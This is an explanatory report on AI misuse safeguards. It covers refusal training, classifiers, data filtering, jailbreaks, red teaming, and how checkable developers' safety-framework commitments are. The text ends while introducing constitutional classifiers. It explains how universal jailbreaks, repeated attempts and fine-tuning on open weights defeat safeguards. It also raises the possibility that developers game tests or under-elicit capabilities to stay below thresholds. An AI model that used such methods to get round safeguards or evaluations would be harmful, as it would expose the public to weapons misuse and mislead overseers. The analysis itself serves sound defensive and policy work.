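# Safeguards against misuse of AI models: which commitments can be checked, and how well the measures hold

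## What misuse safeguards are and who has promised them

Misuse safeguards are measures that artificial intelligence (AI) developers take to stop people from using their models to cause serious harm, such as by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Some change the model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests, while others work outside it, such as filters that screen each message or checks on who may open an account. Since 2023, most leading developers have publicly promised to have such safeguards ready before they release a model with dangerous abilities.

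Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, through an error or because training has left it with aims of its own. Work on that problem is called alignment (giving a model the aims its makers intend) or control (limiting the damage if that fails). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has one team for safeguards against misuse and others for control and alignment. The techniques overlap, however. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies training models to refuse harmful requests as "behavioral alignment", although in its taxonomy that training is meant to stop would-be weapon makers.

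The promises mostly concern frontier models. RUSI, a British defence think tank, defines these as general-purpose models at the cutting edge of capability, typically large language models and often trained with a great deal of computing power (RUSI, 2026). It also distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the larger system built around it. Many safeguards belong to the system, so the same model can have strong safeguards in one product and weak ones in another.

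The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines safeguards as technical interventions that developers make to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. In practice the word also covers steps that are as much administrative as technical, such as vetting customers or closing accounts.

Protecting a model from theft is a separate job, usually called security. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine what it can do. Safeguards depend on security because someone with a stolen copy could remove them and run the model unobserved, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

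### The path of one request

Suppose a person with little training in biology wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. The chatbot is a hosted model, meaning it runs on computers the developer controls and users reach it over the internet.

The person first needs an account. At this point the developer can turn away users from countries under sanctions, ask for proof of identity, or limit the model's riskier abilities to researchers it has vetted, an arrangement known as trusted access. Each option has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum notes, for example, that identity checks raise privacy concerns and may shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

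When a user submits a request, a classifier can screen it before it reaches the model. A classifier is a separate model or component that estimates how likely a text is to involve harmful material, and the system can block any text that scores too high. But a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may ask about the same pathogen, so a strict classifier blocks many legitimate scientific requests, a fault called over-refusal. Each extra check also adds some delay.

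If the request gets through, the model may still not help, either because the developer trained it to refuse or because it lacks the knowledge. It may lack the knowledge because the developer removed dangerous material from the training data or tried to erase the knowledge afterwards. These can look much alike to the user, but refusal training changes the model's behavior and not its underlying abilities, so anyone who gets around the refusal can still use the model's knowledge.

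If the model starts to answer, another classifier can read the output and cut it off. This helps when a request looks innocent but the answer would be harmful.

In the last step, after the conversation, the developer monitors for patterns across many exchanges, because a person can collect dangerous information through questions that would not individually trigger a filter. The developer can then warn, suspend or ban the user. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 of the bans. Those figures cover every kind of breach of its usage policy, so readers can learn little from them about attempts at severe harm. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards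 after security incident*.

Developers stack these measures, an approach usually called defence in depth, because none of them is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease. The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently. If the same trick gets past the input check, the model's refusal and the output check, the three layers offer little more protection than one.

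The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts all this into three classes:

- **System safeguards** prevent a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. The two classifiers and the model's own refusal belong here.
- **Access safeguards** keep dangerous people away from the system entirely, as identity checks and bans do.
- **Maintenance safeguards** make sure that the other measures stay effective over time.

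Maintenance deals with new methods of attack that may appear after the developer has tested its safeguards. It is easy to overlook because it plays no visible part in handling any single request. It can include a process for finding and fixing new weaknesses and a schedule for repeating the tests.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey that the research centre GovAI published in August 2026, groups the measures differently. It lists five current practices: filtering of training data, techniques applied after the main training, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Evaluation fits this list less well because it produces evidence about whether a model needs safeguards and whether they work, but does not itself block anyone. The institute's scheme keeps that evidence separate from the safeguards.

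### Jailbreaks, red teaming and open weights

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks worry people who think about weapons, because a long project raises many questions and a jailbreak that stops working after one answer is of limited use. The AI Security Institute deliberately looks for universal jailbreaks in the systems it tests, as uktech.news' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes.

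Red teaming is the authorised attempt to defeat safeguards, for example by looking for jailbreaks, in order to find their weaknesses. Developers do some of it themselves and hire or invite outsiders for the rest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* mentions a bug bounty with hundreds of participants, which pays anyone who reports a jailbreak of concern. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists more easily than it can prove that none does, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use.

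Nearly everything in the path above depends on the developer running the model. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it without an account or monitoring, and delete any filter that comes with it. That leaves only the safeguards the developer built into the weights, and further training on examples that users choose (fine-tuning) can undo the model's refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix.

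Of the safeguards in the request path, removing dangerous material from training data is probably the most likely to keep working after a model is released, because it leaves less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. In October 2026, however, the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

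Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap persists, an ability that a company now guards with classifiers on its hosted models may appear in a downloadable model about a year later, whatever the company has promised.

### How the promises arose

In July 2023, several leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test their models for dangerous abilities. Later that year, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, to show how they were putting such commitments into practice. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which accompanied this request, already described the scheme that later policies follow. Under this scheme, a company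 would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific countermeasures at each one, and be prepared to pause development or release if the countermeasures were not in place.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of their own. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had joined by December 2025, and twelve of the twenty had published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found in *Second Key Update* (2025) that the number of companies with a policy more than doubled during 2025.

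These documents, generally called safety frameworks, mostly rest on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have a set of safeguards and security measures in place. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model meets the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers abilities such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI's duty to reduce the risk begins during development. Anthropic's lower threshold, the counterpart to "High", was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such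 as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
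| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but on METR's reading only nine state a level of ability that would call for them. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not. The last row also matters because a company whose tests fail to draw out what a model can really do may never notice that the model has crossed a threshold. It could then keep its promise and still release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

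The "if" in these commitments was hypothetical until 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) concluded that safeguards might therefore soon become "load bearing". A filter that lets some harmful content through does little damage while the model is too weak to help much with a weapon, but once the model is strong enough, the case for releasing it depends on the filter.

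Developers keep changing their frameworks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Developers have decent reasons to revise their policies when the technology moves this fast. But they can usually amend their own promises, although a few laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its word has to know which version was in force when a given model came out.

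The harder problem is vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's requirement that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says that it works out how the harm could come about, picks safeguards for each route, and decides how to measure them and how effective they must be. An internal advisory group can ask for more tests. OpenAI may do all of this conscientiously, but an outsider cannot tell from the word "sufficiently" whether it did. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that there were few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audit.

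A year without an AI-assisted attack does not show that safeguards work, because it could also mean that nobody capable tried to get past them. Outsiders need other evidence to tell a working safeguard from one that has only been promised.

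## What makes a safeguard commitment checkable

A safeguard commitment is checkable if an outsider could use specified evidence to decide whether the company had kept it. This depends on how the company words the commitment and what it discloses. A company may keep a promise that nobody can check, so checkability is not a measure of honesty.

There is no standard list of what a checkable commitment needs. The seven parts below are a synthesis of ideas from researchers who have graded companies' promises or designed rules for managing risk:

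- **Trigger**: the event that brings the duty into force, such as a model reaching a given score on a named test.
- **Measure or outcome**: what the company will do, such as screening every request with a classifier, or what it will achieve, such as keeping novices from getting useful help with a weapon.
- **Metric and threshold**: the quantity the company will measure and the value it has to reach.
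- **Test conditions**: how the company will measure it, including the skill, time, money and access of the people who play the attacker.
- **Evidence**: what the company will disclose, and to whom.
- **Checker**: who decides whether the evidence is good enough.
- **Deadline or consequence**: when the company must have done all this, and what happens if it has not.

A simple promise needs only some of these seven. If a company says it will publish its test results within 30 days of every release, outsiders can look for the document and check its date. All seven matter when the promise is about how well a safeguard works, because people can disagree about what counts as working well and how to check it.

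A trigger for stronger safeguards can have real effects and still be hard to check. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Because "many" and "well-protected" have no fixed values, outsiders can see that OpenAI made the announcement but cannot tell from the wording whether it came at the right time.

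### Adequate and binding are different questions

A commitment can be checkable, adequate or binding without being either of the others, though people often confuse the three. It is adequate if keeping it would hold the risk to an acceptable level, and binding if the company cannot drop or weaken it whenever it likes. A promise to publish a report on every model is checkable, but keeping it stops no attacker. Outsiders have no way to tell whether a company is keeping a promise never to release a dangerous model, although that promise commits the company to a great deal.

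*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria in three categories: effectiveness (whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it), adherence (whether the company is likely to follow it) and assurance (whether third parties can confirm the other two). Effectiveness is close to what "adequate" means here, and assurance is close to "checkable". Adherence is broader than "binding" because it also covers whether the company has the staff, money and skill to do what it promised. A company can fail to keep a binding promise because the technology it counted on does not exist yet.

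Their rubric also covers how commitments are worded. They point out that two people can read an imprecise commitment and come away with different ideas of what the company has promised. They want the description to be complete enough for a third party to carry out the framework independently, as a scientist should be able to repeat a published experiment.

### Pairing a level of danger with a level of protection

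Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to connect the trigger to the safeguard, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They use two kinds of measurement:

- A **key risk indicator** is a measurable sign of how dangerous things have become. Usually it is the model's score on some test of ability, but it can also be a fact about the outside world, such as how much criminals use AI models.
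- A **key control indicator** is a measurable sign of how well the protections work. For misuse, it could be a score on a set of jailbreak tests, or the number of jailbroken exchanges found each month once the model is in use.

The risk indicator and the control indicator each have a threshold, and if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For misuse, these are the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold. If the company cannot reach the safeguard threshold, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development until it can.

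A third quantity, the risk tolerance, justifies the choice of a particular pair. It is the most risk that anyone is prepared to accept. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a model without safeguards would add a 4% yearly chance of some disaster, and that the tolerance is 1%. If safeguards stop a share *s* of that risk, the remaining risk is 4% × (1 − *s*), so *s* must be at least 75%. If the next model would add 10% without safeguards, *s* must rise to 90%. A safeguard that was good enough for one model can thus be too weak for its successor, even if nobody has found a new way around it. (Real risks are messier, since an attacker whom one safeguard stops may try something else.)

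In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must reach a certain level of security for the model's weights to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. They note in a footnote that it is still hard to link abilities to risks in this way with current methods. The structure of such a commitment is clear, but nobody yet knows how to set its numbers with confidence.

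They also think that regulators, not companies, should ideally set the tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI developers mostly don't state their tolerance. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes risk thresholds as often implicit, so outsiders have to infer them from a company's actions, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

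A control indicator is useful partly because it separates how much protection a company needs from how the company will provide it. Engineers can replace one classifier with another, or move effort from filters to account checks, without changing the company's commitment.

### What twelve frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used this scheme to grade the twelve published safety frameworks. They wrote 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers initially scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm promises, such as "we will", scored higher than discretionary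 ones, such as "we may consider".

The table leaves out two of the four groups, because thresholds belong mainly to risk analysis and safeguards to risk treatment.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% |
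| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 28% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied, for each criterion, the best provision written by any of the twelve companies. It is 51%, almost three times the median, so companies could improve considerably by borrowing from each other. But the ceiling is only 28% for risk analysis, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt governance practices long used by banks and airlines, whereas mature methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

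In the study, no company scored above 10% for stating a threshold for its misuse safeguards in numbers. Companies did better at stating one in words. OpenAI scored 75% for separating the aims of resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting access to trusted users. Anthropic scored 50%, and Meta scored 10% for an undefined promise to bring risk down to "moderate levels". No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards would meet its own threshold.

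Outside verification of safeguards was almost absent. OpenAI and G42 each scored 25% because they described some process for outside verification but kept the right to decide whether to use it. Anthropic scored 10%, and the other nine scored 0%. OpenAI has since begun to let outside groups assess its safeguards, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026.

Triggers had some of the same problems. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for stating capability thresholds in numbers, and seven scored 10% or less on how often they would test. But precise schedules are evidently possible, since Naver, which has one of the lowest overall scores, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

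Companies also write more precisely about security than about safeguards. The best score for security measures was 74%, against 40% for safeguards on deployed models. Amazon, for instance, names the encryption standards it uses. Security teams can draw on decades of established protocols, which probably explains much of the gap. This suggests that companies are vague about safeguards partly because the field is young, and not always because they are being evasive.

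### How a phrase can empty a promise

Many of the low scores result from undefined terms. Most companies define their capability thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying what counts as meaningful. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from having the model. To test whether a model has crossed such a threshold, a tester has to know whose ability to measure, at what task, compared with what other help, and how large an increase matters. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology specifies that the person is a novice and that the comparison is with the tools of 2021, but not how large the increase must be. Two honest testers could run the same trial, find that novices did 15% better with the model, and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

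The phrase "as appropriate" makes a commitment depend on the company's own opinion. G42 says it will seek outside advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate". If it never does, it can say that advice was not appropriate. The word "may" has the same effect. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is serious enough, so it could leave the system running without breaking this commitment.

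OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized" is only partly checkable. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company also promises to explain in Safeguards Reports how it verifies the safeguards. An auditor with the right records could check that each step took place, but not whether the leadership was right to judge the risk sufficiently small.

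Including numbers in a safeguard commitment does not always make it checkable. xAI defines the harm it wants to prevent as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept, so the figures don't establish how well the safeguards have to work.

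Companies have sometimes loosened their wording. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in February 2025 to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but dropped this commitment from the August version. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "will" update its safety cases through red teaming, then changed this to say they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It had also given a doubling of the historical pace as an example of its threshold for AI-driven AI research, but later removed the figure.

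Such changes may reflect lessons the companies learned, or they may affect only what the companies publish. Without a log that gives reasons, outsiders cannot tell these cases from a weakened commitment. Anthropic, however, explained its changes at length when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The study grades companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company with careful internal practices and a thin framework would score badly, while one that writes a good framework but does little would score too high. The criteria also cover whether a commitment exists but not whether it is any good, so a company could earn full marks for a precise capability threshold set far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The benchmark is also SaferAI's, since the criteria come from Campos and colleagues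 and several people worked on both papers.

Other graders have reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The exact order of the companies is therefore not very informative. The finding that no company had quantified how well its safeguards perform is more reliable, because readers can check it against the frameworks.

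Some of those documents are now out of date. SaferAI scored an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, and most of that framework dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

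### What happened to an earlier set of promises

The other large study assesses companies' conduct using public evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence that companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

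A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. Otherwise it scored zero. This rule is strict because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other commitments and still score zero on them. The 54% is best read as the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm.

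The rule matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average could not exceed 21%.) The low average shows that the public could not tell how well companies guarded their weights, a year or more after most of them had made a public promise about it. It does not show that security was poor, because companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and some of the signatories largely do not develop models.

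Vague or poorly targeted promises can also raise scores. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies passed because they made no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to mark.

Wang and colleagues also incidentally measured how vague the commitments were. Two of them scored every company on every indicator separately, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Even random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, since each score was either zero or one. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements. Some indicators, such as whether a company "protects children", could cover almost anything. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the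 detection of child sexual exploitation.

They recommend that each commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also want commitments tailored to each company and accompanied by regular public reports. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to what it has done. This makes a company's claims easier to check, though the company still chooses what goes on the page.

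### Three hard cases

A company's promise to red-team its models before release can be checked against records of whether anyone tried to defeat the safeguards. But the company could keep that promise by asking two employees to spend an afternoon on it, then releasing the model whatever they found. To be worth much, the promise would also have to specify a result. The White House commitments had this weakness, and Wang and colleagues ask how much red teaming the government had wanted. Of the signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed even that their red teams had covered all the listed risks.

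Anthropic's policy of 2025 had nearly the opposite problem. It required safeguards strong enough that people with realistic access and resources would be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. This standard describes the attacker, allows for the occasional leak, and compares the model with what people could use instead. If the company met it, it would have done something important. But "highly unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and "consistently" could mean half of all attempts or nearly all of them, so the company and its critics could look at the same test results and disagree about whether it had met the standard.

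The third case is a promise that "jailbreaks will succeed less than 1% of the time", similar to an example Stelling and colleagues give of a measurable threshold. Even with a number, the promise is almost useless without a description of the test, because a weak safeguard may pass if testers type harmful questions without disguising them, and a strong one may fail if skilled testers have a month.

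Even a demanding test can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose testers try 200 methods of attack, and 199 never work but one works every time. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the company has kept its promise, but anyone who learns the working method can get whatever they want. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The risk from a 1% rate therefore depends on how many attempts people can make before the company notices and bans them.

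### Rewriting a vague promise

This invented promise follows the usual wording: "We will not release a model with dangerous biological capabilities until we have sufficiently minimised the risk of misuse." The steps below make it checkable, using numbers that are also invented.

1. "Dangerous biological capabilities" needs a trigger. The company could write that the duty applies if novices who use the model complete at least 20% more steps of a harmless stand-in laboratory task than novices who have only a search engine. It should also promise to run this trial before every major release and at least every six months, or it could avoid the duty by not testing.

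2. "Minimised the risk" needs an outcome. The company could promise that skilled outsiders will be unable to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. This leaves its engineers free to choose and change the safeguards.

3. The outcome needs a metric and a threshold. A jailbreak could count as universal if it gets useful answers to at least 70 of 100 secret questions. The safeguards pass if no team finds one within 300 hours of work. This measures the best attack that anyone found, so a single method that always works can no longer hide inside a low average.

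4. The test needs conditions. There could be five teams of two people, all with experience of breaking such safeguards. Each team gets $20,000 for computing and the same access as a paying customer, and works on the exact version that the company plans to release. The rules should also state whether a team may open a new account after a ban, since real attackers can.

5. Outsiders need evidence. The company could publish the number of teams, the hours they worked and the best score out of 100. The questions, answers and methods of attack would go only to the checker, in confidence.

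6. Somebody has to judge the result. The company could name an outside organisation that writes the secret questions, grades the answers and publishes its verdict without the company's approval. The last condition would be new. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

7. The promise needs a deadline and a consequence. The company could agree to wait for the verdict before release, and to fix the safeguards and repeat the test if any team succeeds. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after the release, the company would have 14 days to fix it or else limit the model's biology answers to vetted users.

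The revised commitment is much longer than the original and still requires some judgement. The graders have to decide what counts as a useful answer, and the stand-in task may be a poor guide to what a real weapon would require. But two outsiders with the checker's verdict and the release date would now almost always agree on whether the company had kept the commitment.

Even with the new wording, the promise could be inadequate. A 300-hour test would give false assurance if the likely attackers could spend 3,000 hours. The promise is also still not binding, because the company could delete the clause next year.

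### Objections to precise thresholds

Schools and hospitals that are given numerical targets direct their effort toward what is measured, and AI companies would do the same. A company could train its classifiers on the kinds of attack in the test and neglect the rest. It could also make only a half-hearted effort to draw out what the model can do, so that the model tests below the capability threshold that triggers the commitment. Stelling and colleagues mention a related argument, that overly rigid commitments can distort how companies assess risk.

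The risk that a company will game its test is a good reason to design the test carefully. Secret questions, new teams of attackers and an outside grader all make gaming harder, and the company can also report what happens in real use. The risk is a weaker reason to prefer vague promises, because a company can get around the word "sufficiently" by declaring its safeguards sufficient. A company that passes its test but has other evidence of a serious weakness should still act on that evidence, and a good commitment would require it to.

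A second worry is that publishing details, such as how a company's filters work or which attacks nearly succeeded, would show attackers its weak points. The worry is legitimate, but much more so for some parts of a commitment than for others. An attacker learns little from the fact that five teams failed to find a universal jailbreak in 300 hours, but would learn a lot from the teams' notes. The company can publish the result and show the notes only to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, as Alaga and colleagues propose for audits of frameworks. If a test fails, the company can withhold the details until it has fixed the problem.

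Evidence from weight security, where the case for secrecy is strongest, also suggests that companies could disclose more. Using only public documents, Wang and colleagues found that each weight-security indicator had been met by at least one company. Some companies evidently thought it safe to disclose that much, so the others would need a specific reason to withhold the same information.

The most serious objection is that the science is too young, so a company that picks a threshold now may pick a bad one and end up defending it. Nobody can say with much confidence how much 300 hours of resistance to expert attack reduces the risk of a biological attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of established risk management in frontier AI as comparatively limited. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases,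 which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges how hard it will be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

This is largely right about the link between a test result and real-world risk, and the low peer ceiling for risk analysis is consistent with it. But most of the seven parts do not depend on that link. A company can already say when it will test, how skilled the attackers will be, what it will publish and who will judge the result. It can also label a number as provisional, explain how it chose that number, and publish its reasons for any change. If the number turns out to be wrong, outsiders can at least see that, which they could not do with a word like "sufficiently".

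## Blocking harmful answers: training, data filtering and classifiers

Measures that block harmful answers differ widely in how much they cost, what a tester can measure, and whether they still work once someone else has the model's weights.

### Training the model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. The developer then trains the model on examples of the answers it should give, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. If the preferred answers include refusals of dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse.

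Refusal training adds little to running costs because it doesn't require a second model. Testers can measure what share of harmful requests the model refuses, and what share of harmless ones. The share of harmful requests refused depends heavily on how hard testers try to get around the training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which included many of the most effective attacks then known. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its own training blocked 14% of them.

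Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to get at it. Drawing on earlier studies, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the effort at a few hundred training steps, at negligible cost. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of text.)

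Some researchers try to remove harmful knowledge after pretraining, which they call unlearning. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful examples while preserving its processing of harmless ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking worked about as well as data filtering as long as nobody altered the model. But when they trained the protected models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the protection quickly wore off. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to.

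### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter for training data. The first stage flagged documents containing at least two keywords from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. About 92% of the training documents were not flagged and needed no further review. A small classifier then scored the rest and removed those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

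The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. So the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge.

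Filtering also removes useful text. The crudest version of the filter, which deleted everything the keyword list caught, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a better trade-off by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the rest of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was far smaller than frontier models.

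Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though a model that knows less about a subject might be expected to be worse at recognising what to refuse. For toxic language, however, other researchers have found that filtering sometimes makes models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, and fails on general tendencies, which a model can display without any specific knowledge. If they are right, hacking is a difficult case for filtering, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

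Filtering does not help when the request includes the missing information. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" version of the test, which gave them a passage containing the answer to each question. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone with the same tool could read the passages without the model's help, so the model would add little. That is probably true of a small model, but less so of one that can explain what it finds and adapt it to the user's problem.

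Outsiders know little about how frontier developers filter harmful content from their training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several companies had mentioned doing so. None gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented classifiers for blocking harmful answers. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

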